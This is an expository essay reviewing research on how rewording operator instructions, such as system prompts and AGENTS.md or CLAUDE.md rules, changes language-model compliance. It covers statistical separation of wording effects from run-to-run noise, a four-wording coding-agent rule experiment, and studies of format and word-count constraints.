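# How rewording an operator's instructions changes what a language model does

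## Operator instructions, rewording and how its effect is measured

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text. A few companies train them, and many more build products on them, such as an airline help desk, a tutor, or an assistant that edits code. Companies that build these products rarely retrain the model. They configure it mostly by describing in ordinary language how it should behave. The same instruction can be worded in many ways, and different wordings do not always produce the same behavior. The effect of rewording is difficult to measure because a model's behavior also varies when the wording stays the same.

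Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude models should act, uses "operator" for the companies and individuals who reach a model through its programming interface, typically to build a product. Users are the people who talk to the finished product. One person can be both, such as a developer who uses their own app. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls operators "developers". Operators mostly instruct the model through the system prompt, a text that the product places before the conversation and that the user often cannot see. In coding tools, a file in the project folder, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, serves much the same purpose.

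An operator that wants short answers can write in the system prompt, "Keep answers to two or three sentences unless the user asks for more." This is free-text customization. If the model's vendor offers a verbosity switch with the values low, medium and high, the operator can pick low instead. The switch is a fixed setting, a parameter with a closed list of values. A written instruction can include details that the switch can't, such as a number or an exception, but a vendor can test all three values of the switch.

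Neither one guarantees a short answer, since the model still writes it. Some settings are binding, though, because ordinary software enforces them outside the model. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, states that CLAUDE.md reaches the model as context, not as enforced configuration, so anything that must hold belongs in a permission rule.

### What counts as the same instruction

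Anthropic gives the example of an airline whose system prompt includes the line "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." The airline could also have written "Even if someone asks, do not discuss current weather conditions", or "Never talk about what the weather is like right now, including when a customer asks." All three are equivalent because they require the same behavior in the same circumstances. "Avoid the weather where you can" is not equivalent, because it leaves the model a choice and also covers tomorrow's forecast. "If a customer asks about current weather, decline to answer" is closer, but it doesn't cover the case where the model brings up the weather unprompted.

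The ordinary notion of a paraphrase is looser. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as stretches of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure, and shows how much having the same meaning can depend on context. "We met at the club" means the same as "We met at the nightclub" only if the speaker is talking about a nightclub.

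*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change to an exam question if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. An operator's instruction has no answer key, so it can't be checked this way. Two versions of it are equivalent only if they require the same thing across all the requests that might come in, and whoever checks them has to imagine those requests.

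Plenty of research on system prompts does not compare equivalent wordings. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same user requests under different system prompts. Every model was more willing to refuse when the prompt prioritized refusing than when it prioritized answering, but the prompts did much less to help models tell harmful requests from harmless ones. As the researchers point out, the prompts asked for different things, so this is not an effect of wording.

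### Operator text, user text and test scenarios

An experimenter can reword the operator's standing instruction, the request a user types, or the scenario in a test. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) reworded an operator instruction, testing one rule for coding agents in four wordings. Romanou and colleagues reworded exam questions, which count as user requests. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded scenarios in which a model must decide whether to see to a living subject or an object first. On the 262 dilemmas whose new versions passed a check that their meaning was unchanged, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living subject first.

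Much of the available evidence concerns requests and scenarios, and there are good reasons not to pool it with evidence about operator instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator's messages like those of a relatively trusted manager, and a user's like those of a relatively trusted adult member of the public. If training succeeds in that, the same words should carry different weight depending on whether an operator or a user writes them.

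Experiments that move instructions without rewording them suggest that position matters. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), most of the leading models tested did worse when a set of checkable instructions was in the system message than when it was at the start of the user's message. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, ran a similar comparison on newer models. Each model wrote an essay under as many as 160 rules, and a program checked each rule. At 160 rules, moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's turn raised the share followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Few operators write 160 rules for one essay, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to ordinary products. But if position alone can raise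 compliance in one model and lower it in another, findings about reworded requests do not automatically apply to system prompts.

The texts also have different purposes. A user's request concerns one task, while an operator's instruction has to work in every conversation, whatever users say. Rewording a scenario changes the description of a situation rather than an order. A model that makes the same choice when a dilemma is reworded has shown steady judgment about that dilemma, but this is only loosely related to whether it would follow a rule about the weather in all three versions.

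### Separating wording from chance

A model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different behavior on each run. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that some variation remains even at zero because of how the hardware processes many calculations in parallel. Two wordings will therefore nearly always show different compliance rates, even if the wording has no effect.

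In an invented example, an operator writes one rule in five equivalent wordings and runs each 100 times. The model complies in 92, 88, 90, 71 and 94% of runs. The range across wordings, highest minus lowest, is 23 points. The mean is 87%, and the five rates differ from it by 5, 1, 3, −16 and 7 points. The squares of those differences add to 340. Dividing that sum by four (one less than the number of wordings) gives a variance of 85, and the square root of the variance is a standard deviation of 9.2 points.

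Some of this is run-to-run noise. If a model complies with probability p, its observed rate over n independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With 100 runs per wording, that is 7.4 squared percentage points for the wording at 92% and 20.6 for the one at 71%. The average over all five wordings is 10.6, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If the wording made no difference, the rates from five batches of 100 runs would still vary by about that much, and the highest and lowest would typically be seven or eight points apart.

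Standard deviations do not subtract, but variances do:

observed variance (85.0) = variance from wording (74.4) + variance from noise (10.6)

The estimated wording effect is the square root of 74.4, or about 8.6 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same identity, the law of total variance, to separate differences between test questions from differences between repeated answers to one question.

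With 10 runs per wording instead of 100, noise alone would produce a variance of about 106, more than the 85 observed, so the same five percentages would not be evidence of a wording effect.

The 8.6 comes mostly from the fourth wording, which scored 71%. Without it, the remaining four have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, slightly less than chance would produce, so there is no detectable difference among them. Chance affects which conversations fail, but the operator's choice of wording affects the failure rate across all of them. An operator who chose the fourth wording would see the rule fail in about 29% of runs until somebody rewrote it.

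Published studies often lack the repeated runs that this calculation requires. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question once, and they note that their estimate of sensitivity to wording is therefore an upper bound that includes noise. *Read and Ignore* (2026) includes a pilot with reworded prompts for AI agents. In one scenario, a small model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. But the pilot had only 80 runs for two models and four rewordings, or at most ten on average for each combination. At ten runs, a rate of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0% and 100%, but the true difference could be much smaller.

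A sounder design measures random variation between runs separately from the effect of wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asked each question ten times in one wording to measure the noise, then in 30 wordings at temperature zero to measure the effect of the prompt. Haase and colleagues ran 10 prompts 100 times each on 12 models, asking for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and repeated runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated runs for 34%.

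Most of the 36%, however, probably comes from asking for different things. Several of those prompts asked for something new, for instance by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. The four minor variations, which included a plain rephrasing and a version with typing errors, scored about as well as the original on quality.

Other choices in a test can matter more than wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyzes a safety benchmark in which other language models judged the answers. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for under 0.5% of the variance in the average score, compared with 43.8% for the choice of judge, although another 12.4% came from the effect of wording varying between judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four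 wordings. Messing also shows that adding questions to a test reduces the error from the choice of questions, but not the error from the prompt if all the questions share one.

### Why the range grows with the number of wordings

The range is the figure that people tend to quote, and it has an awkward property. A new wording can widen it or leave it alone, but can never narrow it. Suppose one wording in five is bad, like the fourth in the example. A test of two randomly chosen wordings then includes a bad one 36% of the time, a test of five 67%, and a test of twenty 99%. The model is the same throughout, and only the search has become more thorough. If the rates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9.2 points, the expected range would be about 10 points for two wordings, 21 for five and 34 for twenty. (Compliance cannot exceed 100%, so these figures are rough.)

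*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on benchmark questions in their original form and in up to five paraphrases. The number of distinct answers kept rising as paraphrases were added.

Ranges from studies with different numbers of wordings therefore can't be compared directly. The standard deviation does not tend to grow with the number of wordings, but an estimate based on only a few is imprecise. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the 95% interval around the example's standard deviation of 9.2 runs from about 5.5 to 26.

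### From accuracy to behavior

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) helped establish early on that small changes to a prompt can matter. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, they changed only the formatting of prompts that included a few solved examples, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model of the time. The sensitivity persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. A format's performance on one model was only weakly related to its performance on another.

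In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of instructions rather than their format. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for a set of benchmark tasks and removed the faulty paraphrases by hand, which left about 175 to 240 per task. The study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of one model, Flan-T5-large, by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Some extreme pairs are to be expected among so many paraphrases, but the choice of instruction made a statistically significant difference on 21 of 25 tasks.

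Mizrahi and colleagues also concluded that a company that will use one fixed instruction does not need good results from every paraphrase. It can test many, keep the best, and check that one on fresh examples, since the top score is probably due partly to luck. The weak relation that Sclar and colleagues found between models suggests that the company may have to repeat the tests when it changes models.

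Both studies used models that are now old, most of them small, and both measured accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Researchers disagree about how much of the early gaps came from scoring errors. Romanou and colleagues tested more recent models on six multiple-choice exams. The most harmful type of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average score by 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 5.7 points.

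Operators usually care less about a model's exam scores than about whether it refuses, keeps to a length or obeys a rule. Later work also tests these behaviors, and Tsuchida and colleagues tested them with the kind of text that operators write.

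## One coding rule written in four ways

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit a project's files and run commands until it finishes a task. Many coding agents start each session by reading the project's context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Over 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, according to its website. The file is ordinary text with no required fields, and its entries can be style rules such as "Single quotes, no semicolons" or instructions such as running the tests before every commit. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md instead, but one line in that file can import an existing AGENTS.md, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

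The exact wording of such a rule is often accidental. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) studied 83 open-source projects and surveyed 99 developers. Of those developers, 72% said they let an AI help write their rule files, and 48% added rules bit by bit as errors turned up. The study also sorted 504 rule changes by motive and classed 89 as refinements, meaning that the developer improved the phrasing or strategy but kept the core intent. Developers who reword their rules presumably expect it to make a difference.

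### The experiment

Tsuchida and colleagues wrote one rule, which asks for a marker comment, in four styles: direct, explanatory, conditional and prohibitive. They gave each version to agents working on 86 programming tasks from 10 repositories, using four combinations of model and agent software. They ran each task three times with each wording and combination, for 258 runs per wording on each combination and 4,128 runs in all.

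A marker comment suits this kind of test because an agent is very unlikely to add one out of habit, so a marker in the code is almost certainly there because of the rule. Many real rules require things an agent might do anyway. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) separated rules that go against an agent's defaults from the rest, partly by running tasks with the rule withheld to see what agents did without it. All 12 models tested scored lower on the rules that went against their defaults than on the rules as a whole, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Agents would probably score high on a rule requiring readable variable names however it was worded, so testing that rule would reveal little about the effect of wording.

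These invented sentences illustrate the four styles:

- Direct: "Add the comment `agent-edited` to every file you change."
- Explanatory: "Add the comment `agent-edited` to every file you change, so that reviewers can find your work."
- Conditional: "When you change a file, add the comment `agent-edited` to it."
- Prohibitive: "Do not leave any file you have changed without the comment `agent-edited`."

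Strictly, only three of the four versions are equivalent. The direct, conditional and prohibitive versions require the same marker, while the explanatory version also gives a reason, which can change how the rule applies in unusual cases. An agent that knows the comment is for reviewers might sensibly leave it out of a file that no reviewer will open. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends giving reasons partly because Claude can generalize from them. Its example is a ban on ellipses, which works better if the operator adds that a speech engine will read the answer aloud. The reason matters little, however, when the only thing measured is whether the marker appears.

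### How far apart the wordings were

The table gives the compliance rates that Tsuchida and colleagues found under the least and most successful wording for each model.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Range across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% | 78.0% | 13.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3% | 71.6% | 54.3 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.4% | 20.4% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | below 1.5% | below 1.5% | under 1.5 points |

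Sonnet 5 broke the rule in about 28% of runs under the best wording and 83% under the worst. Sonnet's failure rate with its best wording was also seven percentage points lower than Opus's with its worst. A team that moved from Sonnet to the more capable Opus to get its rule followed could therefore see more failures if it also reworded the rule badly.

Qwen3-Coder-Next has the narrowest range because it almost never followed the rule, which left little room for one wording to do worse than another. The narrow range is therefore not a sign of stability. Each row also combines a model with particular agent software, which may account for part of the difference between rows.

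Noise alone is unlikely to explain either range. At a compliance rate of about 70%, the rate measured over 258 runs has a standard deviation of just under 3 points, so four equally good wordings would typically span about 6 points. Sonnet's range is roughly nine times that, and Opus's is a little more than twice that. If the runs are independent, chance would produce a range as wide as Opus's in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

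Tsuchida and colleagues used a Friedman test and paired tests. A Friedman test suits designs that run the same tasks under every condition. It ranks the wordings separately on each task. If an agent adds the marker in three out of three runs under one wording, in two under each of two others, and in none under the last, the ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. If the wording made no difference, each wording's average rank over all the tasks would be about 2.5. The test calculates how often chance would produce averages at least as far apart as the observed ones. Because the ranking is done within each task, a hard task can't count against one wording more than another.

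A significant Friedman result means only that at least one wording differs from the others. To find out which, researchers use paired tests to compare two wordings at a time on the same tasks. Four wordings make six pairs, so four models require 24 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 24 would look significant by luck, unless the researchers tighten the threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

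Two rates near 70%, each from 258 runs, must differ by about eight points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The best and worst wordings on Opus 5 easily exceed that threshold. But all four Opus rates fall within 13.8 points, so at most one of the three gaps between neighboring wordings can be as large as eight, and the order of the wordings is mostly uncertain. On Sonnet 5, at least one gap must be 18 points or more. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, all four wordings tie at zero on nearly every task, which leaves very few tasks for a ranking test to use.

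### Why a condition might cost compliance

Tsuchida and colleagues found a penalty for the conditional wording, which is a little surprising because a condition that is always met should make no difference. One plausible explanation is that an agent told "When you change a file, add the comment" also has to notice that the condition applies while it is fixing a bug.

Claude Sonnet 5 may be especially prone to this. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* warns that the model reads prompts literally, particularly at lower effort levels, and does not silently extend an instruction from one item to another. It advises operators to state the scope explicitly, as in "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one". In the invented example, a very literal reader might decide that "when you change a file" does not cover a file it has just created, or that one comment is enough. "Every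 file you change" makes the second mistake less likely. If something like this happened in the experiment, part of the penalty comes from a small difference in meaning, not just from wording.

In *Instruction Best Practices*, a blog post about rules for coding agents, Mészáros put four different conditions in front of the same ban on a Python testing tool, `unittest.mock`. An exact condition ("When writing tests for src/payments/") worked best, and a general one ("When writing tests") worked nearly as well. A broad category ("When working with external services") came last, behind even a condition about databases that had nothing to do with the task. Mészáros reports over a thousand runs per finding but doesn't name a model or give compliance rates, so the post is weak evidence. The four conditions also cover different situations, so this isn't a test of equivalent wordings. Whether a vague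 condition does more harm than a precise one is still worth testing, and would be easy to test.

Huang and colleagues found weak evidence on the other side. Across their 12 models, agents followed conditional rules 79.7% of the time and plain commands and bans 76.0%. This difference is small, and because the two groups contained different rules, the commands may have asked for harder things. An LLM judge was also involved in 87% of the verdicts, and it agreed with a second judge only 62% of the time on a small sample.

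*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* advises developers to replace general statements with conditional rules that have a clear trigger, such as one that requires updating a particular document whenever files in a particular folder change. I don't see a real conflict between this advice and the penalty that Tsuchida and colleagues found.

A condition adds information to a vague rule when it limits the rule to the one place where the rule matters, but a condition that holds in every task only gives the model a chance to misjudge whether it applies.

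### No style works best everywhere

The best style differed from one model to another, so the experiment doesn't support a general rule. Sclar and colleagues found something similar for prompt formats in 2023. Anthropic's advice has also changed with its models. Operators used to write "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." for models that used tools too rarely. Anthropic warns that this wording can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often, and recommends a plain "Use this tool when..." instead. Microsoft (2026) similarly advises reserving "always", "never" and "must" in instruction files for absolute rules.

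Published advice on prohibitions is contradictory. Anthropic tells operators who want a certain format to say what Claude should do, not what it shouldn't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, recommend the opposite for coding agents. They put 18 rules in a CLAUDE.md file, had Claude Opus 4.6 work on 35 bug-fixing tasks, and then removed one rule at a time. The success rate fell by more than five points when they removed any of three rules, all prohibitions, such as a ban on refactoring unrelated code. It rose by more than five points when they removed any of four others, all positive instructions, such as "follow code style".

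With 35 tasks, a net change of two tasks is enough to exceed five points. Only the ban on refactoring had a statistically significant effect by itself, and the researchers acknowledge that it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules. The pattern also disappears if the threshold is ten points instead of five. More importantly, they never wrote the same rule both ways. "Do not refactor unrelated code" and "follow code style" govern different behavior, and the first may help simply because unrelated refactoring breaks tests.

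Zhang and colleagues advise developers not to spend effort on wording. Their main evidence is that rule files picked at random from other projects helped as much as carefully written ones. Both raised the success rate on 58 tasks from 50.0% to 63.8%, although no single comparison with the no-rules baseline was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues measured a different outcome from Tsuchida and colleagues, whose findings look like the reverse. Zhang and colleagues counted fixed bugs, and an agent can fix a bug while ignoring every rule in the file. A developer who only wants working code may therefore be right not to worry about phrasing, but one who needs a license notice in every file can't rely on this result.

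The closest comparison of positive and negative wordings comes from user requests, not standing instructions. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length. Across 11 models, "Answer using exactly N words" got 49.5% compliance and "Never use more or fewer than N words" got 40.8%. Of two wordings that begin with "Avoid", "Avoid using any number of words other than N" got 28.9%, while "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" got 46.9%, close to the positive version. The double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain request.

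The main weakness of the coding experiment is that it used only one sentence for each style. Two "avoid" sentences can be 18 points apart, so a single sentence cannot represent a whole style, whether prohibitive or conditional. In a comparison of nine models, Zhan and colleagues also found that an entirely positive sentence lost 18 points when the number came at the end. Word order, length and choice of verb all vary along with the style. The results of Tsuchida and colleagues are therefore good evidence that these four sentences performed differently, but much weaker evidence about the styles. Testing five or ten sentences per style would separate the effect of the style from the effect of the particular sentence.

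The rule itself is another limit. A marker comment serves no obvious purpose, so a model might treat the rule as less important than one about security or customer data. The rule is also a requirement, so its prohibitive version bans an omission, whereas ordinary prohibitions ban an action and may fail for a different reason. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) links failures to phrasings that name the forbidden thing and so draw the model's attention to it. "Do not mention the weather" does this, but "do not leave out the marker" names something the operator wants. A prohibition could therefore work well for the marker rule and badly for an airline's rule against mentioning the weather.

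Testing a single rule also doesn't show how rewording it affects other instructions. *Imperative Interference* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers rewrote commands in a system prompt as statements of fact, for example changing an order to answer briefly into a statement that answers are brief. This also affected instructions they had not rewritten, and the effects varied by language. Instructions tended to reinforce each other in English and compete in Spanish. Rules in a context file with dozens of them could affect each other in the same way, in which case the best wording for one rule would depend on the rest of the file.

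Project histories mix rewording with other changes, which makes them hard to use as evidence of what rewording does. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* followed 160 rules through the five commits before and after a change to the rule file. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%, but most of the changes added a new rule, so this is mainly a comparison between having a rule and not having one. Developers may also have cleaned up the relevant code in the same commit, which would explain why compliance peaked at 76% in that commit and later fell to about 65%.

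### The file around the rule

An operator can leave a rule's wording alone and change the file around it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested four such changes in 1,650 Claude Code sessions: the length of the file, the position of the rule within it, whether the instructions were in one file or several, and whether a neighboring file contradicted the rule. None had a detectable effect on compliance.

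The rule was again deliberately trivial, a code annotation that any model should be able to add if it reads the instruction. According to a summary of the study, *AGENTS.md Structure Doesn't Matter* (2026), the agents worked on five coding tasks in two TypeScript projects. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as checks. McMillan scored each function separately, producing 16,050 observations.

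The count of 16,050 functions makes the study look more precise than it is. The 1,650 sessions produced about ten functions each on average, and functions from the same session are not independent, because an agent that overlooks the rule at the start may keep overlooking it. The effective sample size is therefore somewhere between 1,650 and 16,050. The study also covers only two projects and five tasks, which is a narrow base for general conclusions. Agents may follow an easy rule in a long or messy file where they would miss a harder one.

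The result is still evidence against common advice. Anthropic tells developers to keep CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. Zhang and colleagues also found no harm from length. Success rates stayed between 59% and 67% as the number of rules rose from zero to 50. But they measured how often bugs were fixed, while Anthropic's advice is about how well Claude follows rules.

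McMillan's null result is compatible with the large gaps that Tsuchida and colleagues found, because McMillan changed only the sentence's surroundings, while Tsuchida and colleagues changed the sentence itself. The studies used different models, and nobody has yet varied both the sentence and the file in one experiment, so we can't conclude that only the sentence matters. Still, if a rule is failing, rewriting it takes less work than reorganizing the file and currently has better evidence behind it.

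McMillan's result on contradictions most needs rechecking, because Huang and colleagues found that placement can determine which of two conflicting rules an agent follows. In 916 runs on nine models, they put opposing instructions in different places and recorded which one prevailed. System prompts, project files such as CLAUDE.md and the user's message tied for first place, followed by tool descriptions and then skill descriptions (reusable instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs). The user's message had no overall advantage over the project file, although according to the AGENTS.md documentation, a user's explicit request overrides everything in the file. The tests covered only four pairs of conflicting rules.

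## Format and length limits under rephrased requests

Rules about format and length are convenient to study because a short program can check whether an answer has exactly eight words or ends with a required sentence. A strict program may still fail an answer that a person would accept. Most of the experiments below reworded the user's request, so they are indirect evidence about operator instructions.

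Each of the 541 requests in IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, asks for a piece of writing that obeys a checkable rule, for example a short essay entirely in capital letters. A model normally sees each request in one wording.

### One request in ten versions

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, added nine variants of every request and tested 46 models on the resulting benchmark, IFEval++. Only three of the nine variants are equivalent rewordings of the request. Three others add distracting material, and three change the constraint. As an invented example, suppose the original is "Describe Rome in at least 100 words, without commas." An equivalent rewording might be "Without using commas, write a description of Rome that is at least 100 words long." A version with a distractor might also ask for a mention of the Colosseum,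 and a version with a changed constraint might ask for 150 words.

Reliable@k is the share of requests for which a model passes all k versions. At k = 10, a model that passes nine versions of a request and fails the tenth gets no credit for that request. Running one prompt k times and requiring k passes would measure only run-to-run noise. With reliable@k, a model can fail because of noise, because of the wording, or because one of the versions is harder.

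GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original requests. It passed both the original and one rephrasing for 93.3% of requests, the original and all three rephrasings for 90.4%, and all ten versions for 78.4%.

GPT-5 passed 519 of the 541 original requests. For 489 of those it also passed every rephrasing, and for the other 30 it failed at least one. For 65 of the 489, it failed a version with a distractor or a changed constraint. About two thirds of the drop from 95.9% to 78.4% therefore comes from failures that appeared only when the request itself was different, so the full drop overstates the effect of rewording.

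GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models overall, and Llama-3.3-70B was the most reliable open model. Both now have much stronger successors.

### How much of the drop comes from wording

The fall from 95.9% to 90.4% can be compared with two extremes. If GPT-5 failed the same 22 requests in every wording, the figure would stay at 95.9%. If its failures were independent, so that failing one version of a request made it no more likely to fail another, the chance of passing all four would be

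0.959 × 0.959 × 0.959 × 0.959 = 0.846

or 84.6%. The observed 90.4% is about halfway between the two. In counts, 22 requests would fail at least once at one extreme and 83 at the other, and 52 did.

So some requests are hard for GPT-5 however people phrase them, while others fail only in certain wordings or on certain runs. This calculation assumes that each rephrasing has the same average pass rate as the original. If the rephrasings were a little harder, with a pass rate of 94%, the figure would be 79.7% if failures were independent and at most 94% if they overlapped perfectly. The observed 90.4% would then be only a quarter of the way from 94% to 79.7%, and GPT-5's failures would be more concentrated in the same requests than they first appear.

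Noise is a bigger problem for the calculation. A hypothetical model that always passes 89% of requests and passes each of the other 11% on 63% of attempts, whatever the wording, would have an average pass rate of 95.9%. It would pass twice in a row on 93.4% of requests and four times in a row on 90.7%. Those figures almost match GPT-5's, even though wording has no effect on the hypothetical model. To attribute GPT-5's drop to wording, we would need to know how often it passes the original prompt four times in a row.

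The measure also matters less to an operator that keeps to one wording. If all four versions have the same average pass rate, that operator sees about 4% of answers fail, not 10%, whichever version it chooses. Different requests may fail under each version, so test cases that passed under a company's old wording may fail under the new one, even if the overall rate is the same.

IFEval++ uses different rephrasings for each request, so it cannot show that one style of wording is worse across all tasks. Testing that would require applying the same few wordings to many tasks.

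### Exact word counts

Zhan and colleagues did this with their word limits, and their data also give a direct estimate of the noise. They ran the plain request, "Answer using exactly N words", in two experiments on the same 100 tasks, with three answers per task each time. Each of the 13 models' compliance rates differed by at most three percentage points between the two experiments.

Rewording had a far larger effect. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 80.7% of the time with the plain request and 24.0% of the time with "Use no word count except N."

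One could object that the second sentence is odd enough to mean something else, and GPT-5.5 seems to have had trouble with it too. When asked plainly for the chemical symbol of gold in exactly five words, it wrote a correct five-word sentence, but under the odd wording it answered "Au". Across 11 models, 9.3% of answers under the odd wording had two words or fewer, compared with 0.5% for the plain request.

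Zhan and colleagues checked for this by asking five people whether each wording required exactly N words, for four values of N. The people said yes in 18 of 20 judgments for the odd sentence and in all 20 for another version, "Your answer should have no length other than N words". The models' compliance with that second version was still 12.2 points lower than with the plain request. Five readers is a small sample, but a team can't assume that a model will follow two instructions equally well just because its staff agree that they mean the same thing.

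Different models also had difficulty with different wordings. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" lowered Opus 4.8's score by about three points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by fifty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly nine points higher with "Never use more or fewer than N words" than with the plain request, while most of the other models did better with the plain request.

Rewording a word-count request can affect which model an operator buys. When Zhan and colleagues ranked 11 models by compliance, replacing the plain request with "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24.1% of the model pairs that did not tie. Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third.

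An exact word count is an unusually strict rule, and operators rarely need one. Zhan and colleagues also tested requests for 8 to 12 words, a keyword used exactly once, and an answer in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. The table shows average compliance for the six models that took all four tests.

| Rule | Positive wording | Direct ban | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly N words | 47.2% | 35.3% | 22.6% |
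| Keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Between 8 and 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Only JSON, with the requested keys | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

When the instruction allowed a range instead of an exact count, the "avoid" wording lowered scores by 9 points instead of about 25. Sonnet 4.6 was almost unaffected, scoring 100% with the positive wording and 98.7% with the "avoid" wording. A request for "two or three sentences" is probably closer to a range than to an exact count, but the 9-point drop may not carry over to sentences.

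When the models failed the keyword instruction, they mostly left the keyword out, perhaps because they took it for a word to avoid. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% with the positive wording to 9.3% with the "avoid" wording, while Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with the "avoid" wording.

The JSON results go in the opposite direction, but most of the gain comes from one model. GPT-4o mini rose from 7.0% to 55.0%, DeepSeek Chat fell from 70.7% to 62.3%, and both Claude models scored zero under every wording. The answers failed because the program could not parse them, and a single introductory sentence before correct JSON is enough to cause that. The models almost never chose the wrong keys.

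### Correct answers in the wrong format

A company that uses a model to sort reviews might ask it to reply only with "positive" or "negative", because a program reads the reply. If the model writes that the customer seems happy overall, the product breaks because the program can't use that reply, even if the answer is correct.

In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) tested whether rewording a query makes models abandon the required answer format. They gave five models 150 queries and five variants of each, for a total of 900 prompts. Some variants changed the vocabulary or sentence structure, and others expanded the query. For questions with a fixed set of answers, only about 22% of the responses to the variants contained the correct label as a whole word. Liu and Meng attribute the rest to models answering outside the allowed set, for example by replying in prose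 instead of with a bare label.

The 78% failure rate is strikingly high, but it doesn't measure how often an equivalent rewording breaks a format. A prose answer breaks a rule only if the reworded prompt still requires a bare label, and an expanded query may call for more than the original did. Matching whole words also penalizes a model that gives the right answer in other words.

Liu and Meng found that task type predicted these collapses better than the choice of model. If that holds up, an operator can't avoid the problem just by switching models, and should test each kind of task in its product separately.

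An experiment with eight open models distinguished changes in the answer from changes in its format more clearly. Researchers asked the models to sort news articles by topic and return the result as JSON, using a base prompt and three paraphrases that specified the same task and output rules. They ran each version several times to distinguish the effect of paraphrasing from noise. Models could keep choosing the same topics while the structure of their output varied, and some models were more sensitive to paraphrasing than others. A test that scores only the topics would miss these format changes, as would a person who checks only whether the answers are sensible.

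### Format rules in system prompts

Tsuchida and colleagues tested a marker comment, which is a format rule in a standing instruction. The large swings they found show that the problem extends beyond user requests. Other recent work on system prompts is less directly about rewording.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to classify 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies by how exposed they are to automation. As a check, they reworded the system prompt in three ways but kept the JSON keys the same. The labels agreed with those from the original prompt 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the time. Some answers changed although the required structure did not, the reverse of the pattern in the news experiment.

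Part of that change could be noise. If running the original prompt twice gave the same classification only 89% of the time, the best of the three rewordings would have had almost no effect. Many of the classifications are also close calls, such as whether a technology would mainly replace or assist workers in a given country, and a model's answers to those may well vary between runs under any wording.

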